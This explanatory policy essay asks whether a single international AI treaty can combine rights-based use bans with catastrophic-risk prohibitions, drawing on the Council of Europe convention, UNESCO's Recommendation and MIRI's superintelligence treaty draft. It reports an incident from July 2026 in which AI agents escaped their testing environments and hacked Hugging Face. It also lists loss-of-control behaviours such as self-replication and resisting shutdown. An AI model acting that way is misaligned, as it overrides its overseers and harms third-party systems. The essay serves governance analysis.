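# Can one international AI treaty hold both rights-based use bans and catastrophic-risk prohibitions?

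## The two kinds of prohibition and the ways to join them

International proposals to forbid some kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) come from two groups. Human rights lawyers and campaigners want to stop governments and companies from using AI in ways that violate rights, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour or watching whole populations. Researchers who worry about catastrophe want to stop anyone from building or releasing systems that could cause mass harm or escape human control. Both groups call these limits *red lines*, meaning things to forbid outright rather than merely manage. It is an open question whether one treaty can hold both sets of red lines.

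A *use ban* forbids using AI for a stated purpose because that purpose violates rights. A *catastrophic-risk prohibition* forbids building, training or releasing dangerous systems, whatever their makers intend. A *combined instrument* is one treaty, or a family of treaties under a common parent text, that contains both.

Social scoring is the standard example of a use ban. Suppose a city government collects data on what its residents buy and post and which bills they pay late, has an AI system turn the data into a score, and refuses housing to people who score badly. A ban binds the city and any company that does the same. Residents with low scores are harmed as soon as an official acts on the score. A ban on mass surveillance, another common target, binds police forces, intelligence services and their contractors, and it protects everyone the cameras film. Many of those people never learn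 that a system has identified them, so the harm can build for years before anybody complains. In both cases the software may be legal. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), likewise describes rules of this type as limits on the deployers and users of a system, which may well remain technically capable of the forbidden act.

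Catastrophic-risk prohibitions apply earlier than use bans. Under the first article of a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), each party "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence", which roughly means AI far beyond human ability. The rule binds states and, through them, the few companies with enough chips to try. Everyone is a potential victim, including people whose governments never joined. There may be no harm until the system exists, and by then it may be too late for a remedy. A more modest example is a ban on deploying AI systems that help people make biological or chemical weapons. It binds the developer, but the victims are whoever an attacker chooses, perhaps years after the release and on another continent.

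The difference in timing carries over to enforcement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that a regulator can test a capability before release, but can act against a use only after somebody has misbehaved or suffered harm. Some evidence on catastrophic risk already exists, however. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of its testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source platform, according to a UN scientific panel cited in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The break-in was not a catastrophe, but it involved the kind of escape from control that catastrophic-risk prohibitions are meant to prevent.

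### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known text to list both kinds of prohibition together is the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage it. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Mary Robinson, AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

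The organisers divide possible red lines into AI *uses* (how people and organisations may use a system) and AI *behaviours* (what a system can do). Under uses they give six examples:

- handing nuclear launch authority to AI
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- systems that deceive people into thinking they are talking to a human
- the generation of child sexual abuse material, and hidden manipulation of minors
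- superhuman persuasion that somebody turns on large populations

Under behaviours they give four:

- the uncontrolled release of cyberattack agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure
- systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction
- systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation
- systems that nobody can shut down at once after losing control of them

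The Global Call for AI Red Lines endorses none of these. Its organisers offer them as illustrations and leave the choice and wording to talks between scientists and diplomats. This is a sensible way to collect signatures from people who disagree, but it means the call is not proof that human rights advocates and AI safety researchers have agreed on a common list.

The split between uses and behaviours doesn't match the split between rights-based use bans and catastrophic-risk prohibitions. The campaign classes giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons as a "use", though the reason to forbid it is plainly the risk of catastrophe. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* lists surveillance under both headings. One rule would forbid people to use AI for mass surveillance in public spaces, and another would require developers to build systems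 that cannot conduct public surveillance even when a user asks. So a drafter can write a rights-based limit as a duty on developers, or a limit that guards against catastrophe as a ban on a use. Much of the later argument about definitions depends on drafters having this choice.

The campaign's opening list included the classic use bans, such as those on social scoring and mass surveillance, but its later workshops did not converge on them. The organisers held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six domains came up each time: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and children's safety. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that surveillance is missing, but adds that the campaign still names it among its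 examples. Six workshops are weak evidence, and the organisers chose whom to invite.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines proposes three pillars for any future treaty: a clear list of prohibitions, robust and auditable verification (ways to gather and judge evidence of whether states keep their obligations), and an independent body, set up by the parties, to oversee implementation. One list and one body suggest a single treaty, though the organisers do not say so explicitly.

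In early December 2026 no international agreement on red lines exists, and the deadline will almost certainly be missed. The organisers had hoped that the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, would end with a document setting out clear red lines. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres instead announced a child safety pledge, a network and a fund to help countries build AI capacity, and an initiative on environmental transparency. None of these is an agreed list of prohibitions. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that on 23 November Guterres was still asking states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risk. He wants it within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish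 AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), and the elements he named, such as common testing and independent evaluation, include no outright ban.

The campaign also had a lower target for 2026: a General Assembly resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or a joint statement by willing states launching negotiations. The nearest thing to the joint statement came on 22 September, when leaders and ministers of 21 countries, with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds, which falls well short of opening treaty talks. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom,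 France, Japan and India as absent.

France then issued its own declaration, the Paris Call of 9 November, in which governments and companies promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). It contains no shared risk limits (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026), and CeSIA, which helps run the red lines campaign, complained that it is too weak.

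On 25 November, a General Assembly committee approved a milder draft, which affirms the UN's role in convening talks on civilian AI in development. The vote was 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), and both the United States and the European Union objected to the draft. Several of the objections concerned procedure, so the vote doesn't reliably show what states think of red lines. The American position on red lines is clearer. President Trump told the Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has pressed for red lines of his own, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red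 lines’* (2026).

### How a treaty comes to bind

Suppose that negotiators did produce a text. It would bind nobody on the day they finished it.

A state first *signs* the treaty, which means it accepts the text in principle and must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose, but does not yet owe the duties in it. The state then *ratifies* the treaty by completing whatever its own constitution requires, often a vote in parliament, and formally notifying the other states that it consents to be bound. Ratifying may not bind the state immediately, because a treaty *enters into force* only when it meets a condition in its own text, usually a set number of ratifications. From that day it binds only the states that have ratified it, called *parties*. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, several of which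 have not ratified it.

A state can also attach a reservation or a declaration when it joins a treaty. A *reservation* excludes or changes the legal effect of a particular clause for that state. A treaty may forbid reservations. Where it doesn't, general treaty law still rules out any that conflict with the treaty's object and purpose. A *declaration* only announces how a state understands a clause, for example that "mass surveillance" does not cover border checks. If a statement labelled a declaration reduces a duty, it counts as a reservation. If every government that runs a surveillance programme could join a combined treaty and exclude the surveillance ban by reservation, only the treaty's catastrophic-risk prohibitions would have practical effect.

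The last term, *consensus*, means that negotiators adopt a text only if no state objects, so any one state can block it. One example is the talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and which works by consensus. Guterres had wanted negotiations on binding rules to start by 2026, and activists said that most countries supported work toward a new treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that on 21 November countries at the talks agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Activists blamed Russia and the United States.

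Alternatively, willing states could go ahead without the others. The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017, which coalitions of middle powers and civil society groups achieved although the largest military powers refused to join. However, states that refuse to join such a treaty are not bound by it. That may be tolerable for a use ban, since a ban on social scoring still protects people in the countries that accept it, but a prohibition on superintelligence protects hardly anyone if it leaves out the states able to build it.

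### Four designs

There are four main ways to arrange the two kinds of prohibition.

1. **One text with uniform duties.** A single treaty lists every prohibition, and each party accepts them all at once. Unless the treaty allows reservations, a state that dislikes one item must swallow it or stay out.
2. **One framework convention with protocols.** A parent treaty sets general duties and common institutions. Specific prohibitions go into *protocols*, separate treaties attached to the parent, which states usually join by a separate act. Use bans could sit in one protocol and catastrophic-risk prohibitions in another. The OECD site's post suggests a framework convention as a possible form for an agreement on red lines.
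3. **Separate treaties with cross-references.** States negotiate two treaties with no common parent, and the sets of parties may differ. Each text refers to the other where they touch, for instance by borrowing a definition or by requiring the two supervisory bodies to share reports.
4. **Unconnected regimes.** Each set of rules grows up by itself, and nothing but the good sense of governments keeps them consistent.

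Only the first two are combined instruments, and present practice is closest to the fourth. The Council of Europe's AI convention and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI deal with rights. Separate talks in Geneva cover autonomous weapons, and the September and November declarations concern frontier models. The United States and China have also reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents.

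One argument for combining the two kinds of prohibition is that more states would support the treaty. Guterres observed that 111 of the countries at the July Dialogue had never before joined any discussion of AI, according to allAfrica. Most states will never train a frontier model and have little to offer or gain in a treaty that covers only those models, whereas surveillance and manipulation can already affect their citizens. With broader support, a combined treaty would have a better claim to represent the world. Negotiators would also have more to trade, since a state could accept a limit it dislikes in return for one it wants (*issue linkage*). Finally, the same AI system may endanger both rights and lives, which is a reason to have one set of definitions and one body to apply them.

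The case for separating the two kinds of prohibition is that they need different monitoring and attract different supporters. Investigators learn about social scoring from agency records and the people it harms, but they learn about dangerous models by running tests and counting chips. A committee that does the first well may be unable to do the second. A government that closely watches its own population may still fear an AI system that nobody controls, and would sign a treaty against such systems if it didn't restrict surveillance. If one text contains both prohibitions and requires consensus, that government's objection to the surveillance clause blocks the other clause too.

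## What the existing rights instruments forbid and exempt

Drafters of a combined treaty would have two international texts on AI and human rights to start from. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty that bans no specific use and exempts defence, national security and most research. UNESCO's non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of AI names two uses that states should avoid, social scoring and mass surveillance.

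### What the convention requires

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (treaty number CETS 225) for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico, joined the negotiations. According to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. China and Russia were not involved.

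The convention aims to keep everything people do with AI systems, from design to retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It creates no new human rights but requires parties to apply the rights they already recognise to AI. They must protect privacy and equality, assess risks, document systems that could significantly affect people's rights, and give those people a way to complain.

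Article 16(4) comes closest to a prohibition, but it only requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI where it considers them incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party decides for itself whether a use is incompatible and whether to respond with a ban or a milder measure. The Council of Europe's explanatory report advises governments to consider bans only for unacceptable risks, to check first whether another measure would reduce the risk, and to review any ban so that they can lift it later.

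A city that scores its residents and refuses housing to those who score badly is a public authority, so the convention covers it. Residents must be able to get enough information to contest a refusal, and they must have somewhere to complain. Article 16(4) also requires the national government to consider whether to ban such scoring. One country could allow it with some safeguards, a neighbouring country could ban it, and both would comply. The city may still lose in court under older law on privacy or discrimination, as it could have without the convention.

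The preamble has stronger language on surveillance, where the signatories oppose the use of AI for repression, "including through arbitrary or unlawful surveillance". A preamble helps lawyers interpret a treaty but imposes no duties. The wording also doesn't cover mass surveillance that a country's own law permits, if that law meets international human rights standards.

In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked when the United Kingdom would ratify the convention. The minister gave no date, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She called the convention "flexible" and stressed that states have broad discretion over how they carry it out.

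### What Article 3 leaves out

Article 3, which sets the convention's scope, contains three *carve-outs* (clauses that exclude a subject from a treaty) and a choice about private companies.

A party to the Council of Europe's AI convention "shall not be required to apply" it to AI activities that relate to protecting its national security interests. Those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's own democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the clause a blanket exemption, but misquotes it as covering "national interests", which would be far wider.

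The condition adds less than it seems to, because it refers to duties that states already have. An intelligence agency that uses AI to watch a whole population is still answerable under, for example, the European Convention on Human Rights. But it is exempt from what the AI convention adds, such as the risk assessments, the documentation and the duty to consider a ban. The AI convention still covers ordinary police work, including work on threats to public security, unless national security is at stake. It doesn't define national security, so in practice each government will be the first to judge whether its own programmes are exempt.

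Matters relating to national defence are outside the convention, with no conditions. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work. This differs slightly from the previous carve-out, under which a party may choose to apply the convention to its intelligence services.

**Research and development.** The convention does not apply to research on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a system is available, it must in principle comply, and according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report this includes the design and development that took place before release.

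Private companies that act for a public authority count as public under the convention. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" and declare how. It can apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly, or it can take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. It can change this choice later by amending the declaration.

In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed three declarations on how parties will cover private actors. Norway will apply the obligations to them in full. The EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures but did not specify them. If a private landlord rather than a city scored tenants, the tenants' protection would depend on which kind of declaration their government had made. Opinio Juris seems right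 to argue that this lack of clarity is especially risky because private companies develop and deploy so much of the technology.

Article 34 of the convention forbids all reservations except one for federal states, whose central governments may lack power over their regions. But Article 3 already gives every party most of what it could have gained by reserving out of a clause, without the embarrassment of asking. A ban on reservations may therefore do little to stop a surveillance state from joining a combined treaty and escaping its surveillance ban.

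### How the carve-outs got in

The defence exemption follows from the Statute, so no state had to push for it. The private sector clause was more contentious. Press reports from the last months of the talks described a US-led attempt to limit the treaty to public bodies, with companies covered only where a state opted in. The European Commission resisted. The final text is a compromise that imposes a general duty but lets each state choose how to meet it. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, likewise traces the treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty.

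It is less clear who secured the national security wording. In early 2023 the negotiators moved the drafting into a closed group, reportedly at American request, and civil society observers could attend only the plenary meetings. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) released that December left every provision open to further objections from governments. We also can't infer much about this clause from the dispute over companies, because a government could want companies covered and its own security services exempt. The EU could not easily object, since its AI Act has a similar exclusion.

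In open letters in early 2024, civil society groups urged the negotiators not to grant blanket exemptions to technology companies or to national security. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, had representatives in the EU delegation and also had objections. In 2022 it had asked for a treaty that would prohibit certain uses outright, such as social scoring. In March 2024 it warned that the provisions were so general and largely declarative that states would apply them in different ways.

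The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, was more positive. *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024) reported that the Assembly's legal affairs committee welcomed the finished draft. But the Assembly regretted that the convention treated public and private actors unequally, and urged member states to declare that they would apply it in full to companies. After the first signatures, commentators told Computer Weekly that the treaty lacked enforcement mechanisms and created loopholes (*UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*).

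None of these objections led the negotiators to remove a carve-out, which is some evidence that states will insist on carve-outs in any binding text on AI and rights. However, the negotiators were mostly European governments and their partners, working inside an organisation that cannot deal with defence.

### A defence laboratory under Article 3

Suppose a state laboratory trains a model for the armed forces, and the model can plan attacks on another country's power grid. The table compares this model, at each stage of the AI life cycle, with an equally dangerous one that a state laboratory builds for civilian purposes.

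| Stage | Model for the armed forces | Model with no defence or security purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Design, data collection, training | Outside (defence) | Outside (research) |
| Testing | Outside (defence) | Inside if the tests could interfere with rights; otherwise outside (research) |
| Delivery and operation | Outside (defence) | Inside, including earlier design and development |
| Transfer of a copy to ordinary police | Inside for police work, unless national security is at stake | Inside |
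| Retirement | Outside (defence) | Inside |

The defence exemption keeps the military model outside the convention at every stage until someone puts it to civilian use. The convention would apply from then on according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, which includes "dual use" systems insofar as their intended use is unrelated to national security. The report's introduction states that it is not an authoritative interpretation, so a government could dispute this reading.

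Changing the laboratory's customer or owner makes little difference. If the customer is an intelligence agency, the national security carve-out applies instead of the defence one. A private contractor that does the training counts as acting for a public authority, but the national security carve-out applies regardless of who does the work.

The civilian exemption is more surprising, because a state laboratory with no military purpose can train the same dangerous model, and the convention won't apply until the testing becomes risky or somebody makes the system available. One could argue that training a sufficiently dangerous model is itself an activity "similar" to testing that could interfere with human rights, starting with the right to life, but the clause excludes unreleased research by default, so whoever wants the convention to cover it must first show the danger. If a model breaks out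 of its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, the danger becomes easy to show, but only after the break-out has happened.

### Could a catastrophic-risk prohibition survive here?

Suppose negotiators add an article forbidding parties to develop superintelligence and leave Article 3 unchanged. Article 3 would exempt a party that builds superintelligence for its armed forces. It would also exempt a party that builds it in a civilian laboratory for as long as the project counts as unreleased research, and for superintelligence that period may contain all the danger. A party whose companies build it would have to address the risk, but could do so through voluntary measures. This would leave no useful prohibition, because the new article would forbid little more than a public body putting a finished superintelligence into civilian use.

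The same clause would weaken use bans less. A ban on social scoring would still bind cities, schools and benefits offices, because their work rarely involves defence. A ban on mass surveillance would not cover intelligence services, which is a serious gap, but it would still cover ordinary police forces. So if one scope clause had to cover both kinds of prohibition, and governments insisted on exemptions like these, the clause would mainly weaken the catastrophic-risk prohibitions.

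Combining rights and catastrophic-risk concerns in one document was apparently not the main difficulty, since some of the Council of Europe convention already resembles AI safety policy. Parties must require, where appropriate, testing before first use and after significant changes. For systems that make or substantially inform decisions affecting human rights, the convention's explanatory report recommends, where appropriate, "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", which is very close to what people worried about loss of control ask for. The report also lists the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first AI safety summit in 2023, among the texts that inspired the negotiators.

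Not every treaty needs a defence exemption. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states from developing chemical weapons, and it would be pointless if it exempted military laboratories. A combined AI treaty could therefore give each kind of prohibition its own scope clause. The clause for dangerous systems would cover research and defence, while the clause for use bans would include some exemption for security services.

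The Council of Europe would be an awkward place to combine rights-based bans with catastrophic-risk prohibitions. Its AI convention allows for further instruments on specific issues, but a supplement that covered military AI would conflict with the exclusion of defence in the Council's Statute. Amending the convention itself requires every party's acceptance. A state that took no part in the negotiations, such as China, can join only by invitation, after the convention has entered into force, and with the unanimous consent of the parties. A prohibition on superintelligence would have little value if China could not easily join it.

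Switzerland has decided to ratify the convention, but the member of parliament Linda de Ventura and 14 colleagues filed a motion asking the government to use the Geneva AI summit of June 2027 to start work on a separate, binding agreement about severe risks from especially capable AI. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported on 13 November that the government had rejected the motion, though it partly shared the concern.

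### The convention is not in force

The treaty does not yet bind anyone. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, the latest being Albania in June, and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented before the EU ratified, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), from September, gives the same signature and ratification figures, which the organisation had not updated by 25 November.

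The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. Four more ratifications are needed, including three from member states. Fifteen member states have signed, among them the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, but none of the EU's 27 countries has signed in its own name. The other signatories, besides the EU, are the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay.

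The convention enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth ratification. If all four missing ratifications arrived before the end of December 2026, which is very unlikely, that date would be 1 April 2027. Switzerland intends to ratify, but *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), lists the public consultation on the necessary law for spring 2027.

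Several websites wrongly report that the convention is already in force. For instance, an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) announces entry into force on 1 November 2025, after ratifications by countries including the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova. None of these four has ratified, and France has not signed individually. The mistake matters for the argument about combined instruments because it makes the rights side look further ahead than it is. In more than two years, the first binding treaty on AI has received only one of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force, even though it requires little of the states that join.

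### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021. A paragraph on proportionality says that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." The convention's negotiators left this sentence out, although the Council of Europe's explanatory report lists the Recommendation among the texts they took into account.

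All 193 UNESCO member states at the time, including China and Russia, adopted the Recommendation. But under UNESCO's constitution, a recommendation is weaker than a convention. The General Conference, where every member has a vote, can adopt a recommendation by simple majority, and states do not ratify it. Under its terms, members should apply it "on a voluntary basis". The key sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance uses "should", and the text defines neither term.

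Members have some procedural duties. They must submit a recommendation to their competent national authorities, normally within a year, and report to UNESCO on what they have done, in this case every four years. Governments write these reports themselves, and no inspector checks whether they are using social scoring. UNESCO also offers a voluntary questionnaire, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, which dozens of countries have used to review their own laws and institutions.

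The United States was not one of the 193, because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. It rejoined in July 2023, but in July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again, effective 31 December 2026. As of early December 2026, it is still a member.

China joined in adopting the Recommendation, which opposes mass surveillance. Yet its police have tracked Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang through cameras, checkpoints and a central data platform, a clear case of such surveillance. The simplest explanation is that adopting the text did not constrain China. The Recommendation imposed no legal duty and set up no inspections, and a government can always claim that its own programme is something else, such as counter-terrorism.

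Democracies can also deny that they conduct mass surveillance by calling their programmes bulk interception. In May 2021, six months before UNESCO adopted its recommendation, the European Court of Human Rights found fault with the United Kingdom's bulk interception of communications, but held that bulk interception can be lawful with proper safeguards.

UNESCO's sentence has no exemption for national security or defence, while the convention, which is meant to bind, exempts both. This is consistent with governments asking for exemptions when they expect a rule to constrain them, although different groups of states negotiated the two texts. The 193 governments that adopted UNESCO's text should therefore not be counted as supporting a binding ban on mass surveillance. A better test would be to ask them whether they would accept a definition that covered their own programmes, which nobody has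 done.

The adoption still has some value, because no government was willing to openly defend social scoring or mass surveillance as a legitimate purpose for AI, and campaigners can now quote the sentence to any government that took part. Non-binding statements like this one sometimes become law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was also non-binding, and two UN covenants later made much of its content binding. States did not agree on the covenants until 1966, and the covenants did not come into force until 1976.

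## What frontier AI proposals say about rights, and which states back them

The published drafts of a treaty against catastrophic AI contain very little about human rights. They would ban building dangerous systems, and their few rights provisions mostly restrain the people who enforce the ban. No government has adopted any of these drafts. Governments have signed two non-binding texts from autumn 2026, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models and the Paris Declaration, and neither contains the words "human rights".

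### A treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in November 2025. MIRI is an American research group whose leaders expect superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone.

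The United States and China would lead the coalition. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which acts by consensus, and each could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the system day to day. Other states could join as parties, and the drafters expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly all of them. By default, the parties would refuse to sell AI chips to any state that stayed out.

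The draft bans parties from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how close a given project is to building superintelligence, the parties must also ban training above a compute threshold and research into more capable general AI, and move large collections of chips into monitored buildings.

The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This is a reasonable precaution between governments, because they then don't have to argue about motives. But each party must enforce the ban at home, probably through criminal law, where presuming intent could conflict with the presumption of innocence. It would be safer to confine the rule to disputes between states.

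Unlike the Council of Europe's convention, the draft exempts neither defence nor unreleased research. A military laboratory that wanted to train a model to attack power grids would need approval for a medium-sized training run and could not do a large one. The only concession to secrecy is that foreign inspectors might get less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated checks. The draft therefore already contains the broad scope clause that a catastrophic-risk prohibition needs, although no government has yet had to accept it.

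### Privacy, whistleblowers and civilian use

The rights provisions in MIRI's draft are by-products of its enforcement system. A laboratory planning a medium-sized training run must first show the technical body all its code and data, which may include medical records or bank details. The body's staff get only supervised access, which is logged according to the data's sensitivity and protected against copying or unauthorised disclosure. Inspectors may not take data out of the building. The drafters' notes list personal and health information, trade secrets and classified material as things to protect.

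These rules control how inspectors handle data, but they don't let anybody keep data from the inspectors. If a laboratory withholds too much, the technical body can refuse to permit the run.

The draft gives less protection to people who use a finished model. To check what a data centre is doing, the technical body may have some of the centre's declared work rerun. If that work is a chatbot answering customers, the check could involve replaying their conversations. The article on chip use has no safeguard for users comparable to the one for training data.

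The draft also protects whistleblowers and offers them incentives and protected reporting channels, since an insider may be the only person able to expose a secret project. These measures would not help a police employee who reported that her force was using a permitted model to watch a whole city, because that use would not violate the treaty.

Scientists would bear the heaviest burden. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, and governments would check on them through interviews, informants and intelligence work. The drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and want the ban to be narrow and the checks non-invasive. Human rights law requires governments to show that any restriction on free expression is necessary and proportionate. A combined treaty could apply that test to the research ban.

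Most other people would notice much less. They could keep using existing models, and small training runs would need no approval. The technical body could exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on self-driving vehicles or medical technology. Companies could keep ownership of their data centres. The drafters would let individuals own about $500,000 worth of AI chips (at 2025 prices) without monitoring, partly to spare hobbyists, and they call monitoring home computers morally undesirable.

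This freedom for civilian use also covers harmful uses. Suppose the city that scores its residents rents an existing model in a monitored data centre. Inspectors confirm that the chips are running that model and not training a new one, which is all the treaty requires. The residents who lose their housing have no grounds for complaint under it.

Scher and his colleagues list mass surveillance and police-state oppression among the risks of AI, and they concede that an authoritarian government could abuse centralised chips and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow powers, multilateral controls and transparency as safeguards that governments could add.

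This reply is a fair defence of having the treaty, but it doesn't justify leaving out a clause against abuse of the treaty's monitoring. To show that such monitoring has precedent, the drafters also mention that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans. That precedent would alarm human rights advocates, because campaigners for a ban on mass surveillance want to end programmes of that kind.

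### One agreement or several

The drafters write that in practice they "would expect different aspects to likely be covered by different agreements" rather than by a single treaty. They compare this to nuclear weapons, for which states created the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the American-Soviet arms reduction treaties in separate negotiations over several decades.

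The nuclear agreements divide up the work of controlling one danger, and the drafters were talking about dividing the work against superintelligence in the same way. They weren't discussing whether rights should have a treaty of their own, so their remark doesn't show that use bans and catastrophic-risk prohibitions should be kept apart. A framework convention with protocols would fit the remark as well as separate treaties would. The remark does count against the first of the four designs, one text with uniform duties. If the rules against superintelligence alone are too much for one treaty, a treaty that also banned social scoring and mass surveillance would be even harder to negotiate.

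The drafters also observe that people who don't fear losing control of AI may still support a halt because it would reduce other risks, such as mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful systems. This argument is a way to build a coalition without combining the two kinds of prohibition, but it offers human rights advocates only the side effects of a halt, not a ban on the uses they oppose. A halt would help by stopping the most capable surveillance systems from getting better, but it would leave today's systems in use.

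### Other drafts

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, includes a treaty text. It closely resembles the November draft, also from MIRI, with the same central ban and reliance on counting chips.

Two older proposals, both from 2023, come from other groups. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* would cap the computation used in training. It also proposes emergency plans, talks on an enforcement agency and protection for whistleblowers. An open letter from the AI Treaty campaign only outlines a treaty, with compute thresholds, a joint safety laboratory, shared access to safe models and a commission to monitor compliance.

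The table sorts the four proposals and the two political texts from 2026 by how far each goes in addressing rights. "Limits on enforcers" includes protection for people who report breaches.

| Text | Rights content | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, November 2025 | Limits on enforcers | Safeguards for training data; protection for whistleblowers |
| Text accompanying the book, 2025 | Limits on enforcers | Much the same as the MIRI draft |
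| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | Limits on enforcers | Protection for whistleblowers |
| AI Treaty open letter, 2023 | None | Shared access to safe models, which concerns benefits more than rights |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Preamble only | One sentence on international law |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Limits on enforcers | Confidential channels and protection for whistleblowers |

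None of the six drafts contains a substantive ban on a use that violates rights. The sample is small, and two of the drafts come from one institute. The drafts also don't show that the two kinds of prohibition are incompatible, because they were written to prevent a catastrophe and there was no particular reason to try combining the two. But negotiators who wanted a combined treaty would have to write a rights chapter themselves, rather than just strengthen one from an existing frontier draft.

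### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September 2026, as the UN General Assembly's week of speeches began. The text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, is about a page long. Besides mandatory testing, the leaders want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents and countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They word their most ambitious request most cautiously, asking UN members only to "explore creating" an international institution.

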